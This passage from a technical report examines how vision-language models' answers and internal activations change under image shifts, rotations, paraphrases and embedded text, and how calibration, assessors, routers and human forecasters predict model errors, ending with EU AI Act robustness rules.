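The distance is 0 if a and b point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A distance of 0.02 means little by itself because all of a model's activations might point in similar directions, so Wani and colleagues also measured the distance between unrelated images, which averaged 0.228 for Qwen3-VL-2B. The table gives the drift as a percentage of the distance between unrelated images, first for cosine distance and then for straight-line distance.

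| Change | Cosine distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 4 | 11 |
| Crop or border | 5 | 12 |
| Shrink | 5 | 13 |
| Shrink and pad | 6 | 16 |
| Rotation | 9 | 24 |
| Written instruction | 78 | 83 |

Wani and colleagues conclude that an instruction such as "Answer is B" moves the model's representation almost as far as switching to an unrelated picture. Instructions cause far more drift than geometric changes do by either measure. But the 78 percent figure is weaker evidence of hidden instability than it seems.

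Wani and colleagues averaged these activations over the words of the model's freely written answer. If the instruction made the model write something else, or the same answer in different words, the activations would change because the text did. They acknowledge this problem and put more weight on activations from just before the answer begins. At that point, instructions caused a cosine distance of 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the prompt, and shifts caused 0.005 to 0.011. Instructions still moved the activations more than ten times as far as shifts did. However, the paper compares drift with unrelated images only for the activations averaged over written answers.

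The averages also include cases where the written answer changed. For sideways shifts, the mean drift was 4 percent and the standard deviation 15. Drift is a distance and can't be negative, so most shifts must have moved the activations very little and a few must have moved them very far. Those few may be the cases where the answer changed. The table would have to exclude all such cases to show how much the activations drift when the answer stays the same.

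The result also varies between models. In Gemma-3-4B, instructions caused a drift of 18 percent, slightly less than rotation did (20 percent). Random characters caused 15 percent and an empty box 9 percent, so most of the drift from instructions came from adding a box of characters to the picture, regardless of their meaning.

It may also be useful for a model to represent text that it doesn't use in its answer. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), CLIP, an image encoder used in many VLMs, learns in training both to see objects and to read text. A VLM needs to read when someone asks what is written on a sign. If someone asks about a dog next to the sign, a good model might still represent the words but leave them out of its answer. Its activations would drift a long way while its answer correctly stayed the same.

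Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, similarly found that blurring an image can change a model's internal features without changing its answer. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and picked 83 cases where this hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B's output. In six VLMs, a simple classifier using the encoder's features could tell blurred from clean images 72 to 79 percent of the time, but the first word of the answer changed in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. Zhang interprets this as visual evidence failing to reach the answer. That may be right where the blur hid the evidence, but if the blurred object, such as a bus, is still recognizable, the answer should stay the same.

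### Why distance is not enough

The direction of a change in activations matters as well as its size. Leaving aside a normalization step, the last layer's activation h determines the yes/no margin through

margin = (u_yes − u_no) · h

where u_yes and u_no are fixed lists of numbers for the two words. A change Δh in the activation therefore changes the margin by (u_yes − u_no) · Δh. Suppose u_yes − u_no has length 1 and the margin is 2. A change of length 50 at right angles to u_yes − u_no leaves the margin at exactly 2, while a change of length 3 directly against it flips the answer.

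This may help explain a puzzling result from Rosenfeld and colleagues. They collected hundreds of sets of three inputs: an original, a perturbed version that kept the answer, and a perturbed version that flipped it. At each layer, they measured how far each perturbed version moved the activations from those of the original. On average, the versions that flipped the answer moved the activations at least as far as the versions that kept it, at every layer. But for image changes, the gap between the two shrank in the last layers, where they expected it to be large. In those layers, a small movement in the right direction would be enough to change the answer.

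For rewordings, the gap shrank and then widened again toward the end. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a similar late change in a text-only model. Its later layers increasingly favored the right answer to the original question, but shifted toward a wrong one when the question was paraphrased. The paper presents only a few examples and treats them as a diagnosis, not as proof of the cause.

Rosenfeld and colleagues don't describe matching the two perturbed versions by type. If the version that flipped the answer was more often a 30-degree rotation and the other more often a small shift, part of the gap reflects the larger change to the image. An average gap also doesn't show how often someone could tell from the drift whether a particular answer flipped.

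In Wani and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-VL-2B, instructions caused almost nine times as much drift as rotations but flipped answers only about 1.6 times as often. For each type of change, they also measured Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between neighboring visual tokens. Instructions lowered it by an average of 33.9 across all images and 34.3 when the answer flipped, with standard deviations of about 60. Wani and colleagues associate flips with larger changes in Dirichlet energy, but for rotation the change was smaller when the answer flipped (66.8 against 72.7). Differences this small would be almost useless for predicting individual flips.

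### When changes lead the model to say no

Wani and colleagues also tested two Qwen3-VL models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. They first used blank pictures to find out how the models would answer without visual evidence, and the models almost always answered "no". So when a model wrongly answers "yes", something in the picture probably caused the error.

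Among pictures that had produced a false "yes", perturbations moved the margin toward "no". The average margin reported for flips was −0.96, which corresponds to a 28 percent probability of "yes". This shift removed some false positives, but rotating or shrinking a picture often made the model miss objects it had found before.

Wani and colleagues chose only pictures where the model had wrongly answered "yes", which exaggerates the benefit. Every flip from such an answer is necessarily a correction and leaves a negative margin. A fair count would also include pictures where the model had correctly answered "no". On those, written text and crops often created new false positives, so not every perturbation makes the model more cautious.

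Still, it may be easier to predict which way an answer will flip than whether it will flip. If rotating a photograph mostly turns "yes" into "no", a user knows to doubt a "no" when the photograph is tilted, which they could not learn from the flip rate alone.

### One feature in a medical model

Drift combines every change in the activations into one number. A sparse autoencoder tries to split an activation into parts that people can interpret. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

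x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

Each direction d is called a feature, each f is the strength of its feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards the network for reproducing x accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Ideally, each feature then represents something recognizable, such as a topic or a style of question. *PSF-Med* studied MedGemma-4B using an autoencoder with 16,384 features, only about 77 of which were active at a time.

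The researchers collected 158 cases in which a paraphrase flipped the model's answer about a Boston X-ray. Feature 3818, at layer 17 of the model's 34, often changed a lot between the two wordings. In the pleural effusion example, its strength rose from 0 to 268.

To test whether the feature helped cause the flips, they removed its change and let the rest of the model run:

patched activation = paraphrase activation − (f_paraphrase − f_original) · d

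On average, this recovered 45 percent of the change in the margin, and in 23 of the 158 cases (15 percent) it restored the original answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which uses a related method on text-only models, says that high recovery suggests a failure in one place and low recovery suggests a failure spread across the model. Here, recovery was below 25 percent in 43 cases, so the feature seems to be a major cause of some flips and a minor cause of others.

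The recovery needed to restore an answer depends on the margins before and after the paraphrase. If the original margin was a and the paraphrase moved it to −b, the patch has to recover more than b/(a + b) of the change. In the pleural effusion example, 7 percent would have been enough, and the patch recovered 28 percent. Recovery was above 50 percent in 62 of the 158 cases, but the patch restored only 23 answers. In at least 39 cases, the margin for the new answer must therefore have been larger than the margin for the original one.

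As a control, the researchers applied the same patch to 158 pairs where the answer had not flipped, and the margin hardly moved. This is weak evidence because the patch only removes a change in the feature, and these pairs probably had little change to remove. In a separate check on 30 such pairs, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the feature changed in only three. Patching other features is a better control. In the pleural effusion example, patching ten randomly chosen features recovered an average of 8 percent.

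The 23 reversals out of 158 also need checking because Sadanandan and Behzadan's other paper reports 23 flips among 158 test questions, a different quantity on a different set. The match may be a coincidence, but rerunning the patches would settle it.

### Switching the feature off

*PSF-Med* then clamped feature 3818, setting it to zero for every input. On 4,407 questions, the flip rate fell from 15.6 to 10.8 percent, a relative reduction of 31 percent, while accuracy fell from 78.2 to 76.9 percent. Clamping another feature of similar strength barely changed the flip rate, which was 15.4 percent. Clamping feature 3818 also slightly reduced how often the model gave the same answer with a blank image as with the X-ray, from 66.4 to 63.1 percent, so the model did not become more stable by ignoring the X-ray.

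The best causal evidence here is that changing one internal feature changed how often the answers flipped, but it isn't clear what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal language, strong for "Is there evidence of X?" and weak for "Does this show X?" In their other paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan report a strength of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and zero for the more formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?", and conclude that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about exclusion. Neither description fits the pleural effusion example well, because both of its wordings are fairly formal and ask whether something is present.

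The meaning of the 31 percent reduction depends on what the feature represents. The 4,407 questions go beyond the filtered Boston set, so some paraphrases may not have passed the checks for equal meaning. If some reversed the question, as "Can X be excluded?" does, clamping may have removed correct changes of answer along with the errors. Clamping had its largest effect when paraphrases changed how the question framed presence or absence. Flips there fell from 28.4 to 17.6 percent, compared with 7.2 to 5.8 percent for synonyms. An evaluator could check this by giving the clamped model questions with reversed meanings and counting how often its answers reverse too.

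Other parts of the model also contribute. *PSF-Med* reports that each of the five features that changed most could reduce flips by 18 to 31 percent. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained different layers for consistency, training layers 0 to 10 reduced the average change in margin from 1.87 to 0.26, while training layers 15 to 19 reduced it to 0.38. Training therefore worked best somewhere other than where they had found the feature. All of these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters answering yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They don't explain why a two-pixel shift changes an answer in a different model.

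### Whether internal measures predict failures

None of these studies tests whether internal drift that leaves the answer unchanged predicts a later failure. Wani and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic, and Rosenfeld and colleagues compare activations only after they know which answers changed.

Research on text-only models suggests that internal stability can help predict errors. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) shifted a model's last activation in the direction that most quickly lowered the probability of its answer. They recorded how the output changed, including how large a shift was needed to change the top word, and trained a classifier on these measurements to predict whether the answer was right.

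They scored their method by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the method scored 0.82 for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.65 for an earlier method, but both scored 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier also used the model's original probabilities, so the gain doesn't come from stability alone. They didn't compare the method with counting how often answers change when the prompt is reworded.

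Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems that included an irrelevant number, such as the area of the laboratory floor, and changed only that number. A classifier used the model's activations from before it answered to predict whether such changes would noticeably lower the probability of the right answer. Its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the spread of the model's next-word probabilities. The researchers judged the two to be on par, but with 135 problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.04, so the test could easily have missed a small real advantage.

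Zhang's results show that smaller changes in a VLM's output don't always mean fewer errors. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5 percent of questions wrong in the fifth where blurring the relevant region changed its output probabilities least, and none wrong in the fifth where blurring changed them most. On MMVP, another visual benchmark, the pattern reversed, with 15 percent errors in the least sensitive fifth and 25 percent in the most sensitive. Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, plain confidence was the best predictor of errors in 10, and sensitivity to blur without confidence was best in only one.

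A direct test of drift would use several thousand questions with known answers and perhaps ten perturbed versions of each. The evaluator would record the model's confidence, the changes in its margin, the flips, and the drift just before the answer begins. The questions with no flips are the most informative, because the flip count can't distinguish between them. If, among these, the questions with more drift have more wrong answers, or more flips on ten new versions, then drift provides information that the flip count doesn't.

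Drift would also have to improve on predictions made from confidence and margins. To test this, the evaluator could train one predictor on confidence, margins and flips and another on the same signals plus drift, then compare their AUROCs on new questions. All versions of a question would have to be in the same set, either training or test, so that a predictor couldn't score well by memorizing questions. Pictures with written text would need a separate analysis, since large drift there may only mean that the model can read. Even if drift improved the forecasts, users of closed models usually couldn't measure it themselves because they have no access to the activations.

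## Measuring predictability directly

An evaluator can also measure predictability by scoring forecasts of whether the model will answer each question correctly. This requires questions with known answers, but not flips or activations. The forecasts can come from the model's own confidence, a separate program or a person, and the same scores work for all three.

### Scoring a forecast

Let c_i be the confidence, from 0 to 1, that answer i is right, and let y_i be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To measure calibration, the evaluator sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

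calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy of group b − average confidence of group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. Discrimination is the AUROC from the previous section, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score. The table shows three invented models that each get seven of ten questions right.

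| Confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 95% for right answers, 30% for wrong ones | 0.125 | 1 | 0.029 |

The model that always reports 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the three wrong answers. The last model has a calibration error of 0.125, yet a user who rejected every answer with confidence below 50 percent would keep only correct answers.

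The Brier score reflects both properties, but it also depends on accuracy. If a model answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly and always reports confidence *a*, its Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*). As *a* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the score improves from 0.21 to 0.09, although the confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of forecasts about language models, therefore also uses a rescaled version that gives 0 to a forecaster who always states the average success rate and 1 to a perfect forecaster.

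### Reliability scores for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues scored consistency, robustness and predictability separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers, such as refunds and changes to bookings.

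Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and received five paraphrases of each task. It rated its own confidence after finishing. "Consistency" here means agreement between repeated runs of the same task, so it measures the noise floor. Robustness is the accuracy ratio described earlier, and the overall predictability score is one minus the Brier score.

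Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, especially the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Sensitivity to rewording still varied widely, though the latest models did modestly better.

Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent from run to run. On harder GAIA tasks, calibration and discrimination became slightly worse, while robustness showed no clear trend. These results are some evidence that stability and useful confidence can vary separately, although an accuracy ratio can miss many flipped answers.

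Part of any gain in the overall predictability score could come from higher accuracy, which can itself improve the Brier score. The discrimination results on τ-bench are imprecise. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. If an agent solved 18 of the 26, a discrimination score of 0.75 from a single run would have a standard error of about 0.1.

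Leaving out the faulty tasks improved calibration more than anything else. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and the same can happen with image questions.

These tasks consist mostly of text, so they provide only indirect evidence about how well a VLM's confidence reflects errors in reading an image.

### Confidence when the image gets worse

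Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested image input directly, using 100 photographs of food with four possible labels each. The 19 conditions were the clean images and six kinds of damage, including blur, glare and low light, each at three severities. The models were three versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model family from 2024. Two were compressed to store each number in 4 bits instead of 16. The table gives averages over all the conditions.

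| Model | Accuracy (%) | Discrimination of stated confidence | Discrimination of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

When the 16-bit model stated its confidence in words, its calibration error was only 0.011, but its discrimination was barely better than chance, much like that of the invented model that always reports 70 percent. The probabilities of its answer tokens had a higher calibration error, 0.053, but separated right from wrong answers very well. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports the same contrast, with discrimination of up to 0.99 for token probabilities and at chance level for stated confidence.

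This could partly explain why the agents' discrimination was uneven, since they also stated their confidence in words. Token probabilities might have worked better, but companies often don't provide them for closed models.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that training two Qwen3-VL models to state better-calibrated confidence lowered their calibration error, but their stated confidence did not follow the quality of their reasoning any more closely. The connection was weakest for the visual part of the reasoning. A low calibration error is therefore poor evidence that a model's confidence will drop when it has misread a picture.

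Ferdous also tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on clean images still works on damaged ones. On clean images, 90 of the 7B model's 100 answers passed the threshold. In the worst low light, the model's accuracy fell to 80 percent. The threshold blocked all 20 wrong answers but also 41 right ones, so only 39 answers passed. No wrong answer from this model passed in any other condition either. For the compressed 2B model, 65 answers passed under severe glare, and 12 of them were wrong.

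The 7B model is an example of a fragile model whose failures are predictable. But by the rule of three, 39 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 8 percent. The questions were also fairly easy, because the wrong options were other dishes chosen at random.

### Forecasting success before the answer

A model's own confidence is usually available only after it has processed the question. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes pairing the model with a second system that forecasts, before the answer is given, whether the model will succeed. The paper illustrates this with six invented self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 percent. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a simple formula can forecast either one. Two others show no simple pattern, so forecasting their performance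 would require a more complex method, if any pattern exists.

An assessor predicts from a question whether a model will answer it correctly. Developers run the model on many questions with known answers, record which it gets right, and train the assessor on these results. They then test the assessor on new questions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained classifiers, called assessors, to predict whether each of 41 language models would answer a question correctly, using about 11,000 multiple-choice questions. They combined four ways of turning a question into numbers with three kinds of classifier, which gave 492 pairs of a model and an assessor. They score the model and assessor together because a model that always fails would be perfectly predictable but useless. The score is the share of questions the assessor can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them below a chosen limit. In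 one of their illustrations, a system with 50 percent accuracy scores higher than one with 66 percent because its assessor is much better at identifying the model's failures.

Most of the actual assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC of around 0.7. When the error tolerance fell from 20 to 10 percent, the share of questions they could accept dropped sharply. They did even worse on a second benchmark that was not in their training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention sensitivity to prompt wording as one thing that limits assessors.

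Better descriptions of the questions may make a model's performance easier to predict. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on 19 kinds of demand and trains an assessor on the ratings. It reports that the assessor forecasts performance well on new questions similar to those in training.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that the combined confidence of many language models usually predicted one model's success better than that model's own confidence did. Similarly, Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors partly from the flips of other VLMs.

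### Forecasters for vision-language models

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations of eight open VLMs to predict when they will hallucinate. The VLMs answered 10,000 image questions from six benchmarks, and a language model judged whether each answer contained a hallucination, such as an object that wasn't in the picture. The researchers trained small classifiers on 80 percent of the questions. Using activations from the end of the question, just before the answer begins, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 for seven of the VLMs and 0.61 for the eighth.

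These forecasts are much better than those in PredictaBoard, but the test was probably easier. The six benchmarks range from simple questions about objects to visual illusions and mathematics, and the test questions came from the same six. If a VLM's error rate differed between benchmarks, a classifier could do well just by recognizing which benchmark a question came from.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a classifier that used only the image features, without the question, still had an AUROC of 0.79, which suggests that it learned which kinds of picture tend to go with wrong answers. Such a classifier can be useful in practice, but it may not work on new kinds of picture.

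A related application is the router, which chooses which of several VLMs should answer a question about an image. *VL-RouterBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared routers on 30,540 questions and 17 VLMs. Routers that used both the image and the question did better than those that used only one, so both contain information about which model will succeed. *MHR-Router* (2026) argues that text alone is not enough to make this choice. For example, "What does the sign say?" could be easy to answer from a sharp photograph and impossible from a blurred one.

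The best routers still performed clearly worse than an ideal router with perfect information about which models would be right. A router also doesn't have to estimate the chance of a correct answer, so it can choose the best available model for a question without warning the user that all of them will probably get it wrong.

### Whether people can forecast errors

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues asked 280 online workers to predict how a visual question answering model from 2016 would behave. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 pictures. Some workers learned the result after each of their first 50 predictions. The table gives everyone's accuracy on the other 50, in percent.

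| Prediction | Simple baseline | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is right | 58.3 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| The model's exact answer | 31.4 | 21.3 | 51.1 |

One baseline is to always guess that the model is right, and the other is to always guess its most common answer to that question. Without feedback, people could hardly predict the model's errors, but feedback on 50 examples helped a lot. Explanations, such as maps of the image regions the model attended to, made no significant difference. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), which used the same model, also suggests that familiarity matters. A researcher who worked on visual question answering predicted the model's errors with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a computer vision researcher who didn't, but this compares only two people.

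Some of the model's answers were predictable because it made little use of the image. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and workers who noticed this became much better at predicting its answers. A modern VLM's answers are probably harder to predict, since they depend more on the image. Seeing the same question 100 times also makes patterns easier to find than in ordinary use.

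Evidence on newer models comes from text. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied what people infer about a model's abilities after seeing how it handles a question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them. This may be because people who see a model solve a hard problem expect it to solve easier ones too, but it doesn't always.

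### Feeling able to predict a system

People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire to measure this feeling. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." After validating it with 200 people, the researchers gave it to another 200 who had used a simple program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. These participants saw 20 of the program's decisions and then predicted how it would classify new reviews.

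The correlation between how predictable people found the program and how often they predicted it correctly was only 0.05. With 200 people, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.2. But in a model that also accounted for trust and other factors, people who found the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions, while those who trusted it more made worse ones.

Some changes affected how predictable the program felt or how well people predicted it, but not both. Highlighting important words made the program feel more predictable than showing the same information in a bar chart, but did not improve people's predictions. Adding randomness to the program worsened their predictions without noticeably changing how predictable it felt. But only 25 people used the program at each of the two noise levels, so the study could easily have missed a change of less than half a point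 on the seven-point scale.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how well they understand the system, as they do with many everyday devices. Another possible reason is that reading examples gives people less feedback than making predictions and finding out whether they were right. If VLM users behave similarly, asking them whether a model seems predictable is a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

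### What European rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article doesn't set a maximum flip rate or any other numerical limit, and it doesn't require providers to show that users can tell from a system's confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

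Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a robustness requirement means little until someone specifies what must stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on how people will use the system, what data it handles and what kind of model it is. For a VLM that reads chest X-rays, for example, the diagnosis might have to stay the same across scanners and wordings of the question. Stability under a wrap-around shift would matter less, since no scanner produces one.

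One proposal includes general standards that define the terms, more specific standards for each field, and a shared collection of tests that developers can keep up to date. At the time of the proposal, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks.

However, they define robustness as stable performance, measured by scores such as accuracy. A standard based on this definition could miss answer flips that cancel out in the overall score, as most did when Wani and colleagues shifted images. A standard for medical images would probably also need to limit changes in individual answers.

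As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27 and extended the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027, for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The delay is partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

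### How instability limits forecasts

The main argument for keeping stability tests is that flips limit how well anyone can forecast a model without knowing the exact input. Suppose the model gets question i right with probability p_i when it receives a random version of that question. A forecaster who knows the question but not the version can do no better than predict p_i each time. Over N questions,

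lowest possible Brier score = (1/N) · Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

This is half the expected share of questions on which two versions differ in correctness, the quantity from the section on rewording.

That share was 10 percent for one of the two invented models in that section and 42 percent for the other, so their best possible Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.21. Both models were 70 percent accurate, so predicting a 70 percent chance of success on every question would also score 0.21, which means that knowing the question doesn't help predict whether the second model will succeed.

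This limit matters when people must decide whether to use a VLM before they have the actual inputs, such as when a company chooses a model to read next year's invoices. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat input changes as a form of stress test, like those engineers use to make failures appear sooner. They argue that anyone who claims a system is reliable must define what counts as a failure, state the operating conditions and provide evidence. They also recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to the model or prompt, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

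However, a forecaster who can see the exact input may not face this limit. The invented model, for example, fails only on upside-down pictures. If half the pictures are upside down, the best Brier score without seeing them is 0.25, the same as for random guessing. A forecaster who sees each picture can predict every result and score 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night can be safer than a more accurate car with random failures, because people can take precautions at night.

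Whether flips prevent useful forecasts depends partly on whether the forecaster can recognize their causes. A user can see that a photograph is dark or upside down, but not how it lines up with the model's patch grid. A program with access to the exact pixels might be able to forecast the effect of a two-pixel shift, but none of the studies here shows this. Until someone does, flips from such shifts are a bigger problem for predictability than errors in obviously dark images.

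For a perfectly stable model, each p_i is 0 or 1, so the lowest possible Brier score is 0. However, a forecaster can reach that score only by knowing which answers are wrong.
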